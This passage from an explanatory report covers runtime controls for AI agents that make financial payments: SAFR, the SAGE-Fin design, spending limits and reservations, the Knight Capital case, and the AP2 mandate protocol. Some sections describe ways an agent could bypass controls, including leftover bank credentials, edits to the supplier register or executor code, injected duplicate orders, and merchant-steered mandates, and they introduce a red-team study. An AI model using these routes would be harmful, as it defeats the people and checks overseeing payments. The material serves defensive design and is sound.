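SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. It is a specification, so institutions have to build or buy the components. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, the authority's separate, general guidelines on AI risk begin to take effect in October 2027, and the authority will consult that year on whether agents need additional guidance.

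A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that companies tested the approach on routine payments, treasury transactions, compliance reviews and client materials. The white paper's examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. These examples suggest the design is workable, but the reports of them don't include how many bad actions the checkpoint stopped or how many good ones it delayed.

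The French firm's bank, like anyone else outside the institution, can't see which rules the platform enforces, or whether it enforces any. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a published description of what a deployment may do and how well its operator has tested those limits. The description wouldn't enforce the limits itself, so runtime controls would still be needed. The Singapore authority is working on a related problem in SAFR's next phase with a "know your agent" protocol, described in The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. A customer's agent would give the bank information about its identity, principal (the person or firm it acts for), mandate, origins and reliability, and the bank would then decide what to let it do.

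### SAGE-Fin and the wrong kind of permission

Tang and colleagues designed SAGE-Fin to prevent the errors they had catalogued, which agents make even when they have correct information. As in Gong and colleagues' design, code outside the model approves an exact item. SAGE-Fin also distinguishes between kinds of permission. The executor accepts only receipts issued for execution, so a receipt for reserving a budget cannot authorise a payment.

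SAGE-Fin also records missing or outdated evidence as "coverage debt". If the rules require proof of delivery and the platform has no current document, the agent can't remove the debt by claiming that the goods arrived. SAGE-Fin rechecks the relevant state just before a component uses a receipt, which would catch a mandate that the firm withdrew after approval.

Tang and colleagues apply the same control to an agent's replies and to changes in an institution's policy, as well as to payments. A message promising a supplier payment by Friday may commit the firm before any money moves, and a payment executor alone would not check it. The control also means more work for the institution, which has to define the permitted effects, the evidence for each and how quickly that evidence goes out of date.

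Tang and colleagues tested the SAGE-Fin prototype on 616 cases they had written themselves, and it agreed with their reference specification on all of them. This shows that the software follows the specification. They say it does not measure safety, because a prototype that follows the specification will also allow any bad payment the specification allows.

SAGE-Fin has some evidence from real use, which Gong and colleagues lack. The part that controls replies handled real customer requests at a digital-asset platform, and an operational team independent of the developers reviewed it very favourably. The platform is confidential and did not allow any figures to be published. Because this part approves messages rather than transfers, the review provides little evidence about whether SAGE-Fin would stop a bad transfer.

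### When the rule itself is wrong

An authorisation service can apply its rules correctly and still approve a payment that should not be made. If an employee has added a fraudster to the list of approved suppliers, a fake invoice for €9,200 satisfies every condition and the executor pays it. The executor also overpays the earlier invoice, on which the firm had already paid a €4,000 deposit, if the agent proposes the full €9,200 and no rule compares the amount with what the firm still owes. The signature and the fingerprint prove that the payment matches the approved proposal, even when the proposal is wrong.

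Gong and colleagues accept this objection. They distinguish between what code can enforce, what it can only record on someone's word (such as whether a service arrived), and what remains a human judgement (such as whether a limit is sensible). Requiring two signatures to raise the French firm's limit proves that two people signed, but not that either of them understood the change.

Central rules can make a mistake more expensive. If the platform applied one faulty rule to 400 firms that each had a €50,000 daily limit, up to €20 million could leave their accounts in a day. A clerk's misunderstanding would usually affect only one firm's bills. But engineers can find a faulty rule in one place, correct it for everyone and rerun past decisions to identify the affected payments. They can't do that with a misunderstanding that appears in one model run and not in the next.

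The power to change the rules matters as much as the power to pay, because someone who can replace the authorisation service's code, or sign tokens with its key, doesn't need to deceive the agent. Gong and colleagues want separate people to control such changes, and they suggest requiring more signatures and a delay before a large increase in a mandate takes effect. The delay gives the finance director time to notice that the limit is about to rise from €10,000 to €100,000.

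### Credentials left with the agent

Gong and colleagues' design and SAGE-Fin both depend on complete mediation, which Tang and colleagues make an explicit condition of their guarantees. The condition is easy to break, because an agent can pay without a token if it can read a copy of the bank credentials, for example in a configuration file, or if it controls a browser in which an employee is still logged in to the bank.

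An agent can sometimes bypass this separation even without a payment tool or a bank password. If it can edit the supplier register, it can approve its own payees, as in the earlier case of the supplier that changed banks. An agent that also writes software for the platform might be able to change the executor's code. Access to the finance director's email may be enough if the bank's staff accept payment requests by email.

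Consumers who give an agent their banking password remove the separation, because no authorisation service then stands between the agent and the account. The bank receives what looks like the customer's own login. Chia, the head of the Singapore authority, pointed out in his November speech that a financial institution in this position doesn't know whether the agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its instructions.

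A second check at the bank would protect against some of this. The Business Times reports that in the treasury trials the Singapore authority plans, the company will set its agent's mandate, while the participating banks will set their own controls and decide the terms on which they accept each instruction. The British pizza pilot already works similarly, with Lloyds enforcing the customer's spending limits and the agent never receiving a password. If the French firm's bank enforced the €50,000 daily limit itself, an attacker who stole the platform's credentials would still be bound by it, unless those credentials could also raise the limit.

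Gong and colleagues tried to bypass the executor only within their scripted test. A platform can try this on its real system with a test bank account. It can give a team of attackers everything the agent can reach, including its files, logins and tools, and ask them to move one euro without a token. If they succeed, an injected agent could too, and the €10,000 limit would apply only to payments that go through the authorisation service.

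## Limits on what an agent may spend, with whom and for how long

Once every payment must pass through the authorisation service, the most a firm can lose through its agent depends on the limits the service enforces. Each of the three limits in the French firm's mandate lets some bad payments through, so a firm needs several kinds.

### Kinds of limit

The table adds four limits that the French firm might also set.

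| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | €10,000 | One huge error, such as €92,000 for a €9,200 bill | Many payments just under the cap |
| Cumulative | €50,000 a day | Further payments once the total is used up | Slow losses that stay under the total every day |
| Rate | 10 payments an hour | A fault that makes the agent pay over and over | A few large payments |
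| Payee list | Approved suppliers | Transfers to a stranger's account | Overpaying a real supplier, or paying a fraudster who is already on the list |
| Type of action | Pay invoices, nothing else | Currency trades, or edits to the supplier register | Bad invoice payments |
| Payment system | Ordinary euro transfers | Instant and stablecoin transfers, which a thief can move on within seconds | Bad payments by ordinary transfer |
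| Duration | Ends 31 December | Use of a mandate that everyone has forgotten | Anything before the end date |

On 30 December the agent could schedule a payment for 15 January, after the mandate has ended. The service should therefore compare the mandate's end date with both the day of the proposal and the day the money will move.

Trading agents need further limits because they can lose money without paying anyone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on order value, the share of the account in one position, gross and net exposure, daily loss and the number of orders per period. Gross exposure is the sum of bets on rising and falling prices, and net exposure is the difference between them. An agent with €300,000 on rising prices and €280,000 on falling ones has a net exposure of only €20,000, but both bets can lose money, so a net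 limit alone would miss most of the risk. A daily loss limit can block the next order, but it can't undo a loss that has already happened, such as a 30% overnight fall in a €100,000 position.

The same proposal separates permission to place orders from permission over what to trade. An agent authorised to buy three named shares may not buy options on them, even if the broker and the account would allow it.

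Some limits are set as a percentage of the account. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade on prediction markets, allows a model to put at most 15% of its account into any one market. It also checks that the account can cover each trade and its fees, and it forbids borrowing and transfers between accounts. A percentage cap shrinks as the account loses money, which helps the agent keep trading after a bad run. The cap also grows with the account, so a firm that wants to know its largest possible loss in euros needs a fixed cap too.

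### How small payments get around a cap

An agent limited only by the €10,000 cap could pay €9,200 every minute and send €552,000 in an hour. The daily limit would stop it at €46,000.

If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can still make five payments at 23:50 and five more at 00:05, spending €92,000 in a quarter of an hour. A rolling limit prevents this by counting everything paid in the previous 24 hours. A fraudster on the supplier list could bill €900 a day, which adds up to €27,000 in 30 days without coming near either limit. Catching this requires a monthly limit for each supplier, based on what the supplier normally charges.

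Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, combine the two main limits under the name "bounded action authority". They have in mind agents that deal with customers, for example by granting refunds or changing credit limits. For an agent s and an action a worth v(a), they require

v(a) ≤ κ(s) and Σ v(a) ≤ K(s)

where κ is the ceiling for one action, K is the ceiling for all actions in a rolling period, and the sum runs over that period. An action above κ goes to a person. A breach of K stops the agent from acting alone until someone has reviewed it. For payments that nobody can call back, the sum has to include the payment under consideration, because a breach discovered afterwards has already cost the money.

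Both ceilings apply however confident the model is. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that an agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it treats an ambiguous request as permission, and a confidence threshold would never catch that error. They would also score actions that have no price, such as suspending an account, so that they count towards the ceilings. The French firm could treat a change to a supplier's bank details in the same way. Aldridge and Krawciw do not report a test of these ceilings.

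### Two payments at the same time

A cumulative limit depends on an accurate running total, and simultaneous payments can make the total wrong. Suppose the French firm has used €38,000 of its €50,000 limit by the afternoon. Two of the platform's processes each pick up a €9,200 invoice, from different suppliers, at the same time. Each reads the total, adds its own payment and gets €47,200. Both results are under the limit, so both payments go out, and the firm has now spent €56,400. With ten processes paying invoices of that size, the total could reach €130,000.

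The authorisation tokens don't help, because each one is genuine, fresh, unused and tied to the right payment. The executor therefore has no basis for rejecting either payment.

Agents that share a budget can overrun it if they all check it before any of them spends. *Token Budgets* (2026) reproduces this fault with budgets for model usage. It catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning such budgets and links 11 of them to this fault. In its experiment, three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units and each spent 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had spent anything, and together they used 69 units in all 30 runs. When each sub-agent had to wait its turn and reserve its share before spending, none of the 30 runs exceeded the cap. The experiment confirms the cause and the fix, but it doesn't measure how often a payment platform would have the problem.

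The cure is to reserve part of the limit before paying. *Pollard* (2026) writes the condition as

B + Σ eⱼ + eᵢ ≤ L

where B is the amount already spent, the sum covers every active reservation, eᵢ is the new request and L is the limit. The check and the new reservation must be atomic, meaning that the database performs them as one step and no other process can get in between. For the two invoices:

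- Process A: 38,000 + 0 + 9,200 = 47,200. This is within €50,000, so the service reserves €9,200.
- Process B: 38,000 + 9,200 + 9,200 = 56,400. This is over the limit, so the service refuses.

If the bank then executes A's payment, the service removes the reservation and adds €9,200 to the amount spent. If the bank rejects the payment, the service releases the reservation, and process B can try again. The service should make the reservation when it issues the token. If the token then expires unused, the service releases the reservation once the executor confirms that it never acted on the token.

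*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the method to Patrick O'Neil's 1986 work on databases, and adds that a reservation limits spending only if the provider can't charge more than the reserved amount. If it can, the reservation must also cover the possible excess. For example, if the firm owes a bill in dollars worth about €9,200 and the exchange rate may move by 1% before the bank converts the money, the service should reserve €9,292.

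A process may also crash after making a reservation and leave €9,200 of the limit blocked. *Pollard* lets reservations expire to deal with this. But if the process was only slow, another payment may use the freed amount, and then both go through. *Pollard* excludes this case from its guarantee. *Agent libOS* (2026) has a stricter rule that suits payments better: it releases a reservation only when the operation certainly never started, and charges the full amount when it cannot tell and has no better measurement. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which budgets for possible losses rather than for payments, doesn't return unused reserves immediately. These stricter rules keep total spending within the limit, but the firm may use up its limit on a day when it has spent much less than €50,000.

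### Passing authority to other agents

The French firm's finance director authorises the invoice agent, which may in turn hand freight bills to a specialist agent. As a formula, Tallam's rule that every link must allow an action is an intersection:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃

When several sets of limits apply, their intersection consists of the smallest spending cap, the payees that appear on every list, and the earliest end date.

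| | Finance director | Invoice agent | Freight agent | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | €100,000 | €10,000 | €15,000 | €10,000 |
| Payees | Any supplier | Approved suppliers | Freight companies | Approved freight companies |
| End date | None | 31 December | 31 March | 31 March |

The freight agent's own cap is €15,000 because it also works for larger firms. Here it can spend only €10,000, the invoice agent's limit, because each new delegation can remove permissions but not add them.

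Macaroons, a type of credential that Google researchers introduced in 2014, are one technical way to enforce this. Tallam calls them the closest ancestor of his design. A macaroon is a list of conditions with a code at the end, which software calculates step by step:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, id), and then σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with some text to produce a short code, which nobody can produce without the key. The authorisation service computes the first code from its secret key K and an identifier. To delegate freight bills, the invoice agent adds the condition "freight companies only" as c₁, computes a new code from c₁ using the old code as the key, and passes on the conditions with only the new code. The freight agent can add conditions in the same way, but it can't remove any it received, because it would need an earlier code that it can't work out from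 the new one. When the freight agent proposes a payment, it attaches the macaroon, and the service recalculates the chain of codes from K and checks every condition.

Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, so it needs to expire soon or include a condition that ties it to one agent. A macaroon also doesn't record past payments. The service can check each payment against a limit such as "at most €10,000", but it needs a separate ledger to track how much the agent has spent today.

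Cumulative limits need special care in delegation because taking the intersection doesn't cap their combined total. If the invoice agent passes its €50,000 daily limit to two sub-agents, each stays within the original limit, but together they could spend €100,000. To prevent this, either all the agents must draw on one shared total or the invoice agent must divide its limit between the sub-agents. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, divides the limit by subtracting whatever a sub-agent receives from the delegating agent's allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with €50,000 could have given a sub-agent minus €20,000 and been left with €70,000. The next version fixed the bug. Because of errors like this, a rule meant only to reduce authority needs testing with invalid inputs as well as valid ones.

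Delegation is harder when the agents belong to different companies. South (2025) found in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation paper, that existing login and permission standards work well inside one organisation but lack a clear way to narrow authority as it passes along a chain of agents. If another company runs the freight agent, the French firm's platform should apply the limits itself when the proposal comes back.

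### Agents that share a model or a supplier

Separate limits for each agent give less protection when the agents can fail together. Suppose the French firm has three agents, for invoices, refunds and travel expenses, each with a daily limit of €50,000. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing badly on a given day, all three would fail on the same day about once in a billion days. But if all three use the same model and its developer releases a faulty update, they may all start making the same mistake on the same day, and the firm could lose €150,000.

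Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want each agent to have its own ceiling and a rolling ceiling on the combined spending of all agents that share a model supplier or the software that carries out their actions. The firm might set the combined ceiling at €80,000 a day. It first has to know which agents share a supplier, and Aldridge and Krawciw suggest recording the model and version behind each output.

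A joint ceiling makes the agents depend on each other, though. If a fault makes the refund agent use up the €80,000 by ten in the morning, the invoice agent can't pay anyone until the next day. A small guaranteed allowance for each agent within the ceiling would let it keep paying urgent bills. The ceiling also covers only the institution that runs it. Thousands of other firms may use the same model, and nobody adds up what all their agents could pay out after one bad update.

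### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Automatic limits were already important in share trading before language models existed. In 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million because a program kept sending orders and no automatic limit outside it stopped them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated and gave a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

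Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that flag arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started the old function, which no longer had a working counter.

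In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 397 million shares. This left Knight with a bet of about $3.5 billion that 80 stocks would rise and a bet of $3.15 billion that 74 others would fall. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have made little difference.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits beside them and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing and had to look for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them. Some trading groups also had position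 limits, but these didn't count orders that had been sent but not yet executed. A payment platform makes the same mistake when it counts completed payments but not funds reserved for pending ones.

Knight also checked orders before they reached the router, but those checks couldn't catch the extra orders because the router itself was creating them. Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. On the invoice platform, the corresponding place for a limit is the executor or the bank, after every component that could turn one payment into several.

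Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, was already in force to prevent this kind of failure. The SEC introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

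The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset total. The controls must also be designed to catch duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, because a customer who ran them would be "policing itself". For the same reason, an agent should not be able to change its own payment limit.

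To deal with simultaneous requests, the SEC also told brokers to count orders when they enter them, without waiting for the trades, though a broker may discount orders that its models show are unlikely to be executed. An invoice platform has little use for the discount, since banks execute nearly every valid payment. A broker that can't keep one total across several exchanges may divide the customer's limit among them. A customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five exchanges would have $200,000 at each, and the broker may not raise one share because another is unused. Two payment processes with €25,000 each would likewise never exceed €50,000 together, even without a shared ledger, but one might refuse a bill while the other had enough left to pay it.

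Knight is a good precedent for where to put limits, but it gives little reason to rely on regulation. The company had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they met the rule, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, still gave the subject its own section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The rule covers securities trading and does not apply to supplier payments.

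### Setting and raising limits

The SEC expects a broker to base a customer's limit on the customer's business, finances and past trading, to write down the reasons and to keep the limit under review. A payment platform can base its first limits on past invoices. Suppose the French firm received 1,000 invoices last year, of which 940 were for €10,000 or less, 40 were between €10,000 and €20,000, and 20 were larger. A cap of €10,000 per payment would leave 60 invoices a year for a person to handle. Raising the cap to €20,000 would reduce that to 20 but double the largest possible single mistake. The largest possible loss in a day would still be €50,000, because the daily limit would not change, so raising the daily limit is the more serious decision.

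A firm can also raise an agent's authority for one type of action without raising it for others. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes four levels of authority: the agent assists, recommends, acts with approval or acts alone. The French firm's agent might pay electricity bills alone but only recommend currency trades.

Raising limits automatically after a run of successful payments gives a fraudster a reason to send small, genuine bills for six months and then a large fake one. Aldridge and Krawciw want someone independent of the agent's developers to set and review the ceilings, because developers have other goals for the agent. They also recommend a significantly lower ceiling for an agent that acts alone than for one that drafts actions for a person to confirm.

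Temporary increases can be left in place by mistake. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page, which covers weaknesses in brokers' controls, includes the need to document changes to limits and to make sure that temporary ones are reversed. If the French firm needs €80,000 a day in the last week of December, the software should give the increase an end date so that the lower limit returns automatically.

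The main objection to tight limits is that they make agents useless. An agent with a €10,000 cap cannot pay a €27,000 bill for a machine, however many days it has. Staff may then split the bill into three, which teaches everyone to get around the cap, or ask for a much higher limit on everything. In one version of the *Token Budgets* experiment, the software divided the cap equally between three sub-agents, but each share was too small for the estimated cost of the task, so the system stayed within budget and did no work. South argues more broadly that people want agents for their flexibility, but that it is hard to list in advance exactly what a flexible agent will need, and that a generous list gives it more authority than most tasks require.

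Traders made a similar complaint about the market access rule. One commenter told the SEC that passing orders through a broker's checks would slow some small firms so much that their algorithms would stop working. The SEC accepted that the rule might hurt such firms but decided the protection was worth it. It estimated the continuing cost at $112.9 million a year for 1,375 brokers, or about $82,000 each. Knight's loss was about four times the industry's yearly cost.

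Invoices are an easier case because they rarely need paying within a second, so the service can send a bill above the cap to a person instead of rejecting it. The objection is stronger for an agent whose tasks vary every day, since most of its useful actions may fall outside any list written beforehand.

Better design can recover some of the lost usefulness without raising the total. *Bounded Loops* (2026) considers agents that run out of budget halfway through a task and lose their work. It sets aside part of the original budget for finishing up, because giving the agents extra at the end would mean that the stated limit was not the real one. The French firm could do the same by keeping €10,000 of its €50,000 for urgent bills. The agent would stop paying routine invoices at €40,000 but could still pay an overdue electricity bill that arrived at five o'clock the same day.

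## Consent: what a customer's signed mandate proves

The authorisation service can enforce a €50,000 daily limit without a record of who set it. But a bank or supplier outside the platform needs evidence that the customer agreed to an agent's payment before honouring it.

Suppose the French firm's finance director opens her bank's website. Authentication is the bank's check that she is who she claims to be, for instance with a password and a code sent to her phone. Login starts a session in which the bank treats every request as hers. Authorisation is permission for a particular action, such as a transfer of €9,200 to one account. Consent is her agreement to that action, given with enough knowledge to make the agreement meaningful. If she approves the transfer believing it pays for a different delivery, she has authorised it without really consenting.

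An agent that has the director's password can do anything she can do when logged in, including paying anyone the bank lets her pay, reading years of statements and perhaps adding new payees. The bank sees only a normal login and has no copy of the mandate, so its records can't show whether a €40,000 payment to a stranger exceeded the agent's instructions. The director also can't withdraw one permission and leave the others, because changing the password ends them all.

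A signed mandate records the scope in a form that outsiders can check. The customer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly this text. If someone later changes €10,000 to €100,000, the check fails.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the most detailed public design of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*). Google then gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes login standards, and said in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that this would keep it independent of any one platform. A FIDO Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing payment specifications from it. The official documentation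 still listed version 0.2 in late August 2026.

Many accounts describe an older set of mandates: an intent mandate for what the user wants, a cart mandate for the chosen goods and a payment mandate. Version 0.2 has two types, checkout and payment, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate roughly corresponds to the old intent mandate, and a closed checkout mandate to the old cart mandate.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles.

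| Role | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | Nothing that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the customer the mandate and asks for approval | That the customer has given informed consent |
| Merchant | Offers the goods and signs the final order | The checkout mandate, including any conditions on the goods |
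| Credential provider | Looks after the customer's payment methods, as a digital wallet does | The payment mandate, including any conditions on amount and payee |
| Merchant's payment processor | Takes the payment | That the payment credential belongs to this order |

The trusted surface is a screen that ordinary code controls. The specification forbids any language model there, because a model could describe the mandate wrongly to the customer. The shopping agent is expected to contain a model, and the other three roles may contain one, but every check must run in deterministic code, as on the invoice platform. One company may play several roles or all five. If the agent's developer also runs the trusted surface, outsiders have to trust that it kept the two apart.

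The checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Keeping them separate means that the wallet doesn't need a list of the goods. Both contain a fingerprint of the order that the merchant signed:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed order)

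H is a hash function, as in the authorisation token, so nobody can attach a payment mandate for one order to another.

A closed mandate authorises one exact order or payment. An open mandate states conditions that a later closed mandate must meet. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions for payments, including an amount range, allowed payees and payment methods, a date window, the number of repetitions and a total budget.

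### Buying a pump with the director present

AP2 was built first for cards, and support for bank transfers is planned. This example therefore assumes that the supplier sells the French firm a €9,200 pump through a web shop and accepts the company card.

1. The director asks the agent for the pump. The agent contacts the shop and fills a cart.
2. The supplier signs the final order, for one pump at €9,200 including delivery.
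3. The agent asks the credential provider which cards are available and picks the company card.
4. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, both with the order's fingerprint, and passes them to the trusted surface.
5. The trusted surface shows the director the pump, the price and the card. She approves, and the surface obtains a signature on each mandate.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment credential limited to this order.
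7. The agent gives the supplier that credential and the checkout mandate. The supplier compares the fingerprint with its latest version of the order and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the credential belongs to the order.
8. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts, each containing the fingerprint of the mandate it answers.

If the supplier raised the price to €9,900 after step 5, the new order would have a different fingerprint and the purchase would fail. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, since the customer sees the final order anyway. AP2 mostly adds a better record for disputes here.

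The signature in step 5 may not be the director's own. AP2 lets verifiers accept either a credential belonging to the user or a signature from an agent provider on a list they trust. In the second case, the company behind the agent vouches that she approved. The sample open mandate in AP2's documentation has a key labelled as an agent provider's. Such a signature is good evidence that the provider recorded an approval, but relying on it as evidence that she approved means trusting the provider's honesty and security.

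### Buying the pump while she is away

Now suppose the pump is out of stock and the director is about to go on leave. She wants the agent to order one when it becomes available. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to first repeat back its interpretation of her request. She must confirm this and authenticate herself, for example with a fingerprint. She then approves two open mandates on the trusted surface. The checkout mandate covers this model of pump. The payment mandate allows up to €10,000, payable only to this supplier and until Friday evening.

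Both open mandates contain the agent's public key. A thief who copied them could not use them, because any closed mandate needs a signature from the matching private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. In its published example, the agent may pay one shop up to $200 within an hour, and it closes the mandate with a $199 payment 13 seconds later.

On Wednesday the pump is back at €9,200. The supplier signs an order, and the agent writes two closed mandates and signs them with its own key, without showing them to anybody. It sends the open and closed payment mandates together to the credential provider. The provider checks the signature on the open mandate, then checks that the closed mandate was signed with the key named there and refers to this open mandate. It also compares the price, the supplier and the date with the conditions. The supplier does the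 same with the checkout mandates. If the supplier is unsure what the customer wanted, it can insist that she come back and confirm.

The weak point in this division of work is that the merchant checks the conditions on the goods and also profits from the sale. A dishonest merchant could ship a cheaper pump than the mandate allows, and the credential provider would have no reason to object because it normally receives only the payment mandate. The signed order and receipts would help the firm in a dispute afterwards.

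Reuse is also a problem. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent place two orders for €9,200 under the same open mandate. Each is below €10,000, but together they cost €18,400. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids the shopping agent from reusing an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. Credential providers and processors may refuse the second payment, but they don't have to. The mandatory rule therefore applies to the shopping agent, which the same document treats as a possible attacker. Aviv and colleagues rightly require the verifiers to enforce single use instead. A credential provider could do this by reserving the mandate before it issues a payment credential, just as the invoice platform reserves part of its daily limit.

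A mandate with a total budget for many payments also needs a separate ledger, as a macaroon does.

### What card networks and British banks record

Visa and Mastercard launched agent schemes in 2025, before AP2 appeared. Both tie a card token to a particular agent and let the card issuer see that an agent made the purchase. Under Visa Intelligent Commerce, the customer confirms instructions such as a spending limit, and Visa compares the agent's request with them. Under Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their messages to merchants so that merchants can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. That signature identifies the agent but doesn't establish that the customer wanted this particular pump.

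Mastercard's Agent Pay likewise registers agents and issues tokens to them. Its Verifiable Intent format is closer to AP2 because it records what the customer authorised. Mastercard developed the format with Google, according to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies the format as evidence for disputes, which doesn't prevent a bad payment.

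Britain's open banking standard includes an older arrangement, variable recurring payments, which lets a customer permit a third party to start payments of differing amounts from her bank account. The consent limits the size of each payment and the total over a period such as a day or a month, and it can also specify an end date and the payee's account. The customer approves the consent while logged in to her bank, and she can cancel it there too. The bank refuses any payment outside the consent's terms.

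The French firm's €10,000 and €50,000 limits would fit these fields almost exactly if its account were in Britain. "Approved suppliers" would fit less well, because a consent normally names one payee, so a firm with 200 suppliers would need many consents. The competition authority required the nine largest banks to support "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts, but other uses depend on commercial agreements.

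A clear advantage of the British approach is that the institution that asks for the limits also enforces them. No agent writes the consent, and no merchant has to interpret it. But the bank learns nothing about the goods. It could confirm that a €9,200 payment to the supplier was within the consent, but not whether the supplier had sold the firm one pump or an unwanted service contract. AP2 is meant to cover both the limits and the goods, but it relies on more parties doing their checks properly.

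### Agreeing to payments that nobody has seen yet

When the director signs a closed mandate, she can see the price and the payee. An open mandate covers payments whose dates and amounts nobody knows yet, so she cannot be informed about each one. She can still know who may receive money, how much can leave in total and until when, and how to stop the payments. She should also know that software will choose within those limits without asking her again.

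Daily limits make the total hard to see. Suppose the French firm's invoice mandate runs from 1 July to 31 December. At €50,000 a day for 184 days, it allows up to €9.2 million in payments. A director who approved "€50,000 a day" may never have considered that total, and would probably have refused it. The approval screen should therefore show the largest possible total, and a separate budget for the whole period would bring the real limit closer to what she had in mind.

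The words "approved suppliers" create another difficulty. If the mandate refers to the firm's current supplier list, then a supplier added in October falls under a permission the director gave in July. AP2's payee condition avoids this by naming the merchants inside the signed mandate, but every new supplier then requires a new signature, which a busy firm will find tiresome. A reasonable compromise is to let the list change but require someone other than the agent to approve each addition separately.

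People approve screens without reading them, but a €10,000 ceiling still protects the firm if the verifiers enforce it. If the director didn't read the mandate, though, her signature is weaker evidence that she chose whatever the agent did beneath the ceiling. Who bears a loss from those actions is a legal question that her signature alone doesn't settle.

### When the signed limits are looser than the request

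A customer can read the screen and still sign a mandate broader than her request. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine, so they built a test system and used it to show how this could happen. In their example, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which is supposed to flag a proposed mandate that departs from the request. A software update has loosened that agent's instructions, so it accepts departures that the context seems to justify.

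A merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 camera purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation. Its quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 but doesn't name a payee. The agent copies the range into an open mandate and leaves out any restriction on who may be paid. The screen describes the $80 as headroom for the checkout and shows no warning, and the user approves. Later the merchant charges $80 for the camera. The charge is within the limit and every signature is valid.

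The demonstration shows that this chain of events can happen, but not how often it would. It depended on a weakened consent check. Because it tested software rather than people, it also doesn't show how many customers would notice the $80. The remedies are fairly simple. Code outside the model can compare the proposed maximum with the $50 the user stated. The screen can display the exact maximum and a notice that the payee is unrestricted. Aviv and colleagues also propose that the trusted surface sign only the exact data it displayed. Otherwise, a user could see $50 while the signed field contained $80.

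The units in a mandate can also be ambiguous. AP2's page on payment mandates defines an amount limit as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50. For the budget condition, the page gives a currency but doesn't state whether the number is in cents. If one program writes a €10,000 budget in cents, as 1,000,000, and another reads that number as euros, the limit becomes €1,000,000. The signature is still valid because nobody changed the text.

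### When a seller steers the choice

Somebody may also influence the agent to choose badly among the purchases that the mandate permits. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) is the first published red-team study of AP2, meaning that the researchers attacked the system to find its weaknesses. They built a shopping agent around the early version of the protocol, with the user present, and ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial the user wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use.

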